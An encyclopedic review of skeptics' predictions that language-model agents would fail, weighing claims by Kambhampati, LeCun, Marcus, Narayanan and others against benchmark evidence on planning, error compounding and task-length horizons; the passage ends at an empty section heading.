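# Skeptics' predictions that language-model agents would fail, and how they have held up

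## What critics said language-model agents could not do

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. An agent might book a flight, for example, rather than just answer a question about flights as a chatbot would. Since 2022 a number of researchers and commentators have predicted that such agents would fail. Some argued that language models cannot plan, others that small mistakes must pile up over a long task. Others expected agents to be too erratic to depend on, or doubted that they would soon operate a computer as an office worker does. The companies that build agents have forecast success, sometimes by a particular year.

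### How an agent works

Suppose a user asks for a return flight to Lisbon, leaving on 12 May and returning on the 15th, with a hotel near the centre, for under £500 in total. A program sends this request to the language model with a list of permitted actions: open a web page, click a point on the screen, type text, or ask the user a question. The model replies with text that names one of these actions, such as opening an airline's site. The program carries out the action in a browser, captures what the screen now shows, adds that to the record of the task, and sends the whole record back to the model, which picks the next action. The cycle repeats, perhaps a hundred times, until the model replies that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or money.

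A model booking a trip can fail in several ways. It may buy a non-refundable flight before checking hotel prices, and the two together may exceed the budget. It may click the 13th instead of the 12th in the airline's calendar, then carry out every later step correctly for the wrong trip. The record may grow too long for the model to take in at once, and the spending limit may be lost when the program summarizes it. The same request may also succeed one day and fail the next.

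The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and checks, and any sub-agents, which are further copies of a model that take on part of the job. A careful scaffold might compare the date on the payment page with the date in the request before paying. Scaffolds vary a good deal. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's survey of the code behind several popular agents, describes the central loops as simple, with some programs built around ranking tasks and others around a conversation between roles. Since one model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another, the claim "agents cannot do this" is ambiguous, because it may refer to the model alone or to the model with its scaffold.

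Reasoning training, by contrast, changes the model itself. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long intermediate reasoning, and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, summarized this as training a model on verifiable maths and coding problems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with the breadth of human ability.) OpenAI's o1, the first widely used product of this method, appeared in September 2024. The critics' best-known statements about planning and accumulating errors come from early 2024, before o1, whereas their doubts about computer use come from 2025, when reasoning models were already on sale.

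Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that let researchers compare systems. A human baseline is the score that people reach on the same tasks. Without one, a score of 60% is hard to interpret, because the agent may be doing badly or the tasks may be so vague that people do no better.

### The autonomous agents of 2023

The argument about agents became public in the spring of 2023. On 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an open-source program that took a goal in ordinary language, broke it into smaller tasks and worked through them with a web browser and a folder of files. Within days, Yohei Nakajima, an investor rather than a software developer, released BabyAGI. Fortune (2023) reported that he had seen people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder"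 and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He concluded that his prototype would work better as a general tool for completing tasks, and was surprised when developers began to run his code.

Disappointment with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI came almost as soon as the enthusiasm. In *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, Tom's Hardware said the appeal was that a user could state an objective, walk away and come back to finished work, but judged the programs "more proofs of concept than useful utilities". Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops and ran for long periods without producing a result, and that many developers thought it unfit for production.

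Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* described why early agents struggled, although the firm had every reason to hope they would succeed. GPT-4 could in principle divide a job into steps, but the agents had trouble carrying them out. They failed to step back and repeated one task over and over, or they made up a step that did not exist and stalled, because their environment gave them little sign of the mistake. These programs put a thin scaffold around a model that nobody had trained for long sequences of actions. The scaffold, the training or the nature of language models could have been at fault, and the critics mostly blamed the last.

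### Four families of claim

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, flatly denied that language models can plan on their own. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that the models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". In their sense, a planner must know what each action requires and changes, and must arrange actions into a sequence that reaches the goal without one step interfering with another. They granted that language models have much of this knowledge but denied that the models can arrange the actions, a gap that stays hidden until someone executes the plan. Their evidence came largely from PlanBench, a collection of formal planning problems. They were alarmed by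 the rush into agents, writing that "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

Kambhampati (2024) argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models do "universal approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning or planning. A model puts together a likely continuation of its prompt, word by word, from patterns in an enormous body of text. Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that having a model check its own plans would not solve the problem. Although checking an answer often takes less work than finding it, they said the difficulty of a problem makes no difference to a system that is only retrieving, so its criticism of its own plan is another guess. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, took the opposite view in 2024, arguing that loops in which a model reviews its own work make it far more capable than a single prompt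 does, according to Toback in *The Agentic Surge*, a Duke University staff blog.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, argued that language models' errors must compound. He told a Harvard audience in March 2024 that auto-regressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before, "are doomed". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he argued that every token carries some chance of leaving the set of correct answers, so the chance of a wholly correct answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, and that only "a major redesign" will fix this. He proposed a system with a world model, a component that predicts what an action will do, and a search for the actions that best reach the goal. To plan a trip from his New York office to Paris, for example, such a system would work out that it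 must get to the airport, that this requires a taxi, and that finding a taxi requires going down to the street.

The slides are more about answers than agents, although they list tool use among the things these models do badly. Toback extends the argument to agents, saying that a small error that would be a typo in a conversation may be a deleted database in an agent's work. He also credits LeCun with calling agents built on language models a "recipe for disaster", but does not say exactly where the phrase comes from, so the lecture is a more reliable source for LeCun's view. LeCun did not soften the claim afterwards, and the trade site PPC Land reported that he repeated the word "doomed" at New York University in September 2025.

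Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted that agents would stay unreliable. In January 2025 he argued that no one can build a reliable agent without solving hallucination, the models' habit of stating falsehoods with confidence, and that nobody had a principled solution (Marcus, 2025). He expected agents to be worth trillions one day, but not soon, and probably not this decade outside narrow uses. By the summer, *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) had added two arguments. The first was that agents mimic the words people use when doing a task without understanding what it means to, for example, delete a database. The second was that a job with many steps gives an unreliable system many chances to make a mistake.

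Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more limited argument about reliability. *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, distinguishes what a system can do from what it does dependably. A system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task, but a travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time would fail as a product. They doubted that the methods that reach 90% would reach 100%, and they called it an open question whether anyone can build a dependable system out of parts that behave randomly. In 2026, *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, called for 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy from agents that act alone where mistakes are serious. They did not think language-model agents were on course to reach it.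 They acknowledged that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their own measurements would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They rejected that projection because they expected each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

Critics doubted how soon agents would be able to operate a computer reliably. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel to expect dependable computer-using agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "go do my taxes," and the agent would search through email and orders, chase invoices and file the form. Patel expected this to take longer. He argued that training would be slow because an agent may have to act for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and because images and video take more computation to process than text. He also argued that no collection of recorded computer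 use is as large as the body of text used to train language models, and that ideas that look simple in hindsight, such as training models to reason, had taken years to get working. He gave even odds that an agent could do the tax job by 2028.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published by Patel in October 2025, that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He said that current agents "just don't work", partly because they "can't do computer use". Years earlier, at OpenAI, he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned almost nothing, because a system that clicks at random almost never earns a reward. A language model had to come first. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing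 to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

### Four kinds of claim

These critics are often quoted as if they agreed. They share a skeptical attitude but make different kinds of claims, and different evidence would count against each kind. Some claims are about what is possible, some about how often an agent succeeds, some about whether it is worth using, and some about the mechanism inside the model. A single writer may make several of these claims in one paragraph, as Marcus does.

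One clear success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but people must first agree that the success falls under the claim. The critics' qualifying phrases can make this difficult. Kambhampati and his colleagues said that language models cannot plan "by themselves". They recommend an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and a separate, provably sound checker tests them. An agent that succeeds with such a checker in its scaffold has done what they advised, so it does not refute their claim. Reasoning models are harder to classify. Kambhampati and his colleagues remark in a footnote that training a model on step-by-step data changes the nature of the original training, so it is unclear whether a reasoning model is the kind of system they meant. LeCun's exception for "a major redesign" raises the same doubt.

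A single success does not refute a claim about how often agents succeed. If an agent books the Lisbon trip correctly once, it has shown that it can, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied. Measuring how often it succeeds takes repeated runs, and a large number of them at the level of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues ask for. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time will complete a hundred bookings without a mistake about nine times in ten, while one that is right 99% of the time will do so more than a third of the time. A hundred perfect runs are therefore weak evidence for distinguishing the two agents, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

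An agent's usefulness depends on factors outside the agent, including how much harm a mistake does, who checks the work, and what the user would have done otherwise. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant that occasionally suggests a bad variable name, which is annoying, with an erratic agent running an industrial plant, which is unacceptable. A success rate high enough for the assistant would be far too low for the plant. According to MIT Sloan, Narayanan accepted that agents could browse and shop for their users, but he called such products "pretty much dead on arrival" because people expect more reliability than they get.

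Karpathy's complaint belongs here too, partly because by "agent" he meant something like an employee or intern whom one might hire. In the same conversation he praised the coding agents Claude and Codex, which he used every day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents, noticed that Karpathy's definition differed from his own, so they could disagree about the same software without either being wrong about what it did. Karpathy also called the remaining problems tractable, so a later success would contradict him only if it came well before the end of the decade he expected the work to take.

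Claims about how agents produce their answers are the hardest to test by results. Marcus allows that mimicry sometimes works, so a working agent does not refute his claim. Kambhampati recognized that a correct plan might come from memory or from a real search for a plan, and that the plan alone does not show which. His group therefore replaced the meaningful names in a planning problem with others that hide its resemblance to familiar problems, while keeping its logic the same. The change does not affect an ordinary planning program, but a system that relies on remembered text should do worse. A good score on the renamed problem would count against retrieval as the explanation, but it would not show that an agent can be trusted to spend money unsupervised.

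An explanation of how models work can also outlast the failure it was first used to explain. By April 2025, some months after reasoning models came on the market, Kambhampati had changed his view of where the limit lay. PPC Land reported that he now argued such models still could not go beyond what humanity already knows, and that an agent would have to act in the real world and learn from it to do so.

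## The argument that small errors add up to certain failure

LeCun's claim that errors must compound rests on a simple calculation. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability falls toward zero as n grows, however small e is.

If one token in a thousand goes wrong (e = 0.001), an answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, is right with probability 0.37. At 10,000 tokens the probability is about 0.00005, or one in twenty thousand. An agent can easily write that much, for example in a hundred steps of a hundred tokens each.

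LeCun accepts that training can reduce the per-token error rate, e. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) uses the formula to calculate a half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct answer falls to one half. The half-life is roughly 0.69/e, which is about 70 tokens when e is 1% and about 700 when e is 0.1%, so a tenfold cut in the error rate lets a model write about ten times as much with the same chance of success. The formula rules out correct answers of unlimited length, but for any fixed length, a low enough error rate makes success likely.

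So LeCun needs a reason to think that e cannot keep falling. He gave one to the podcaster Lex Fridman in early 2024. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a selection from the transcript, he says that developers can collect good answers to the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, and train a model further on those answers. He expected the model to produce nonsense on the enormous range of prompts that nobody has covered. This is a claim about how well models generalize from their training, and the algebra doesn't support it.

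### Independence and recovery

In the same interview, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda pointed out that the formula also assumes that e is the same at every position and that an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong.

Independence matters because the same number of errors affects fewer answers when the errors bunch together. If 1,000-token answers average one error each and the errors fall at random, 37% of the answers contain none. If instead a tenth of the answers contain ten errors each, the average is the same but 90% contain none. A model that does well on some questions and badly on others will make errors in bunches like this.

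The assumption of a constant error rate matters more as answers get longer. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake starts at 0.001 per token and falls steadily, halving every thousand tokens, perhaps because the early choices settle most of what follows. The chance of a correct answer then never falls below about 24%. If the rate rises instead, because the model has more text to keep track of, the chance of success falls faster than LeCun's formula implies. Finding out which happens requires measurement.

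Whether a wrong answer stays wrong depends on what the model does next. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains, a language model computes each token from the tokens before it, with no separate memory. A mistake therefore becomes part of the input to everything that follows. The model learned mostly from text that people wrote, so an odd mistake may put it in a situation that its training never covered. Robots that learn only from recordings of correct behaviour have the same problem, because the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

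But the mistake also stays in the text the model reads, so the model can correct it. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice that a wrong result conflicts with a later line and replace it. By LeCun's formula, the extra text should only lower the chance of a right answer, yet reasoning models do better on hard problems when they write more. Reasoning training also gives the model practice at continuing from its own text, mistakes included, which imitation does not. LeCun complained to Fridman that language models use the same computation on every token, however hard the question. A reasoning model can use more computation on a harder question by writing more tokens.

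### When an agent can undo a mistake

Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula is a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an on-track agent goes wrong with probability e, and an off-track agent recovers with probability r. Over a long task, the chance of being on track approaches r/(e + r) rather than zero. If e is 1% and r is 20%, that chance is about 95%. An agent with the same error rate that could not recover would complete a 1,000-step task about four times in 100,000.

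Some mistakes are permanent. An agent booking a trip can correct the date in an airline's calendar, but not after it has paid for a non-refundable ticket. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps and one error in a hundred is irreversible, it makes an irreversible error on 0.01% of its steps. Its chance of avoiding all such errors is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. That chance still decays exponentially, but only the irreversible errors determine the rate. Scaffolds can lower the rate by asking the user to confirm any irreversible step.

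To recover, a model also needs some sign that it has made an error. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and rejects invalid steps, so a model can back up and try again. Miranda proposed testing which formula better describes language models working with such a checker, but did not report results.

There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organization that tests AI models, read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. They found that the newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled in messier settings without clear feedback, where one would expect recovery to be hardest.

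### A half-life for agents

LeCun's formula counts tokens, but users care about whether an agent can finish a job of a certain size. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied similar algebra to job size in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its half-life would be its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

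On this model the chance of success at a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is the half-life. Setting that chance to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% time horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that if this continued, agents would reach 99% success at any given length about four years after they reached 50%. He thought a constant hazard rate suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This is close to LeCun's picture, except that in Ord's version the error rate halves every seven months.

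The early data fitted Ord's model fairly well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about four times shorter. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while Ord's model implies about three times.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the half-life model much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A half-life of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model implies, and more reliable on long ones.

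Some of this gap may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, partly because the original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR (2026) later raised the number of these long tasks to 31. But even a 50% horizon of 109 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, so error in the 50% figure alone probably does not explain the gap.

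### How tasks differ

A more likely explanation is that tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, noting that averaging several exponential curves with different rates produces a curve that falls quickly at first and slowly later. For example, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on two-fifths of tasks and 18 hours on the rest would have an 80% horizon of about 28 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 286 minutes over the whole set, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. These half-lives are invented, but such an agent would fail at a constant rate within each task, and the ratio between its two horizons would still be far from Ord's.

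METR has direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every one of these tasks, only about one in thirty would have produced six identical results. Much of what looks like a 50% chance of failure is therefore a fixed difference between tasks GPT-5 can do and tasks it cannot.

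By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant hazard for a different reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which generalizes the half-life model by adding a number k. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people, whose success therefore drops off more slowly on very long tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose estimated k was no different from that of other models. A k of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes than the half-life model's estimate but still well off.

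Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that we cannot tell from success rates at different task lengths whether the hazard falls within a task. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the same success curve can come from tasks on which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises, if the tasks differ from one another in the right way. So Ord's conclusion does not follow from Hamilton's fit.

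Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls as the work goes on, the single long success is more likely, and if it rises, the two short ones are. Zhao made this comparison on METR's records of more than 60,000 runs and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the runs suggested a rising hazard.

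Zhao's finding is less firm on METR's newer set of tasks. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten leading models showed a clearly rising hazard. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The hazard could rise because errors compound within a task, or because tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Zhao concluded that only tests of the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations.

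### A million steps without an error

Another way to test LeCun's argument is to build a system that should fail if the argument is right. In late 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues) described a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple researchers had made the puzzle a well-known test of reasoning models earlier that year. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

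It did so with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. The scaffold used a new instance of the model for each move. Each instance was given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Because no instance needed the full history of the game, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

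The scaffold then corrected errors by voting. It asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The rule follows from a symmetry between right and wrong votes. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence in which the right answer wins into one in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one.

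Suppose p is 0.99. Without voting, the chance of getting a million steps right is practically zero. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about one step in a million, so the chance of finishing without an error is about 0.36. With a lead of four, the chance is about 0.99, and each step takes roughly four calls to the model. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length. The chance of success still shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, as LeCun said, but voting can make the error rate so small that this hardly matters over a million steps. MAKER's model made about one error per thousand short responses, and a lead of three was enough.

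Voting works only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sample moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the model made repeated errors on a few moves, and one took 18 rounds to settle. They reduced the problem by discarding any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since errors became far more common above about 700 tokens.

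The method also needs a task that someone has already broken into steps, and a model that is right more often than wrong on each. If p were 0.4, requiring a lead of four would cut the chance of a correct step to about 0.16. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the prompt and acknowledged that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They were testing whether language models can carry out a plan, and left it to others to study whether models can find one. Most jobs people would give to an agent do not come in uniform steps with exactly one right answer each. Voting also would not have helped GPT-5 on the third of METR's tasks that it never solved, because more attempts would have produced only more wrong answers.

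### What the argument proves

LeCun's algebra is correct. Even if every objection here holds, an agent that makes irreparable mistakes at a fixed rate will almost certainly fail if the task is long enough. The argument does not show that the rate is fixed, or that it is too high for tasks of the length people need. Those are empirical questions, and the rate has been falling. A better model can lower it, and so can a scaffold that catches mistakes before they become permanent.

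LeCun's exception for "a major redesign" makes it harder to count MAKER as evidence against him. MAKER uses an ordinary auto-regressive model, so it is a counterexample if he meant that the model needs redesigning, at least for tasks that divide as neatly as the Towers of Hanoi. If he meant the whole system, MAKER is such a redesign, although it has neither the world model nor the search that he recommends.

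According to PPC Land, LeCun presented the formula in his September 2025 slides with the words "assuming independence of errors", an assumption he had called very strong the year before. He still called the problem "not fixable" without such a redesign, a conclusion that depends on that assumption.

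## Controlled tests of planning

Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan is easier to test than most of the critics' claims, because researchers have long studied planning with problems whose solutions a program can check. Each problem gives a starting situation, a list of permitted actions and a goal, and the planner must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

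### A planning problem in blocks

In one planning problem, three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, lift a block off another, or stack the block it holds on another. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up A only if the hand is empty, A is on the table and nothing is on top of A. Afterwards the hand holds A, and A is no longer on the table.

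The shortest plan has to interleave the two halves of the goal. The hand lifts C off A, puts C on the table, picks up B, stacks it on C, picks up A, and stacks it on B. Completing one half before starting the other fails in either order. If the hand clears C away and stacks A on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it stacks B on C first, both blocks end up on top of A. Kambhampati's definition of planning depends on this kind of interference between steps.

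A validator can check a plan without foresight. It starts from the initial arrangement and takes the actions in order, testing each one's preconditions and then updating the arrangement. If every action is legal and the final arrangement meets the goal, the plan is valid, no matter who wrote it or whether anyone expected that solution. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Finding a plan can be much harder, because the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, five in 501 and ten in almost 59 million.

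Conventional planning programs search through these arrangements. They read a problem in a formal notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file defines the actions, and another gives the starting situation and the goal. The programs treat the names in these files as arbitrary labels.

### PlanBench and the first reasoning model

In 2022 Kambhampati's group turned problems like these into a test for language models. Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. PlanBench instead uses the kinds of domain found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. A domain is a family of problems with the same actions, such as block stacking. The group reran one part of PlanBench on each new model. That part has 600 block-stacking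 problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 actions to solve. Another version, called Mystery Blocksworld, has the same 600 problems but gives the objects and actions misleading names.

For two years the results supported Kambhampati. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the scores of ten models without reasoning training. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and GPT-4 solved about 35%. No model reached 5% on the disguised copy. The group then put the key to the disguise into the prompt. Language models translate well, so a model that could plan should have recovered most of its score on the plain problems, but GPT-4 reached only 10%.

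The same paper reported the group's first test of o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had come out a week before. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Because the old disguise might have leaked into the training data, the group made a new one from random strings. The score fell to 37.3%, but earlier models had solved none of these problems.

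o1-preview did less well on two further tests. The group gave it 110 larger, undisguised problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 actions. It solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. The group also altered 100 of the small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly called these unsolvable 27% of the time, returned an empty plan 19% of the time, and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan 54% of the time. With random names it did worse, and it also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. For an agent, failing to recognize impossible tasks may matter more than a low score, because an agent that books travel, for example, could make a booking even when the budget is too small.

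Valmeekam and colleagues called the improvement a leap but judged the performance "still far from robust". They also criticized the cost of running o1-preview, which was about $42 for 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, and its plans were guaranteed to be correct. They noted that o1-preview seemed to have a cap on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

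The complaint about cost was soon out of date. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, reported that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 97% of the plain problems and 42.6% of the disguised ones for about $2 per 100 problems. By then the plain set was no longer useful for comparing reasoning models, because they could solve nearly all of it and it could not show how well they would do with more than five blocks.

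### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on steadily larger versions of four puzzles. These were the Towers of Hanoi, a block-stacking puzzle, a puzzle in which two colours of checkers swap sides along a line, and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. A simulator checked every move. The main comparisons were between reasoning models and closely related models that answer without long reasoning, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

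On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both scored close to zero. In the Towers of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then less once they began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left.

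Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same problem size. This result worried critics most, because following a known procedure should take far less work than discovering one. It also makes the study less of a test of planning than its title suggests, because a model that fails when given the method has trouble carrying out a long sequence of steps without error, which is the problem LeCun described.

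Gary Marcus welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, which appeared in his newsletter and then in Communications of the ACM. He took it as confirmation of an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that people invented computers to do such things reliably and that an artificial general intelligence should not be worse at them than a first-year student's program. That is a fair standard for a replacement for conventional software, but it does not bear on whether a model can plan a task of ordinary length.

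The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three, yet the study had counted every failure on those puzzles against the models. Apple's researchers removed those puzzles when they revised the paper. They maintained that the finding still held, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

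Lawsen also argued that the Towers of Hanoi tested how much a model would write. A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, and the number of moves doubles with each disk. By his corrected estimate, a model with 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, but the models failed at about eight. He concluded that they were stopping before they ran out of room, and cited one that had broken off "to avoid making this too long". Apple's researchers had better evidence that the models were going wrong long before length became a problem. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at about move 40 of 255. They also removed the randomness from R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

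When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they mostly got it right, though he could not afford enough trials for a firm result. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. But many agents can write and run programs, and it matters little to their users that the model would have made a mistake at move 40 if it had written out each move itself.

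Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far, so the length of the answer could not explain a failure. The model still failed from about eight disks. Two copies of the model conversing did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. Because shorter answers alone had not been enough, MAKER's later success with 20 disks owed something to its strict division into single moves and its voting.

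Results differed on the river-crossing puzzle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that Apple's researchers had offered as their fallback. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. Solution length alone was evidently a poor measure of difficulty, and the collapse in one model's scores in early 2025 did not reliably predict how another model would do a few months later.

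In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. His claim would be easy to check, but it is weak evidence because he works for a company that sells reasoning models and cited no rerun of the puzzles.

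### Language models against planning programs

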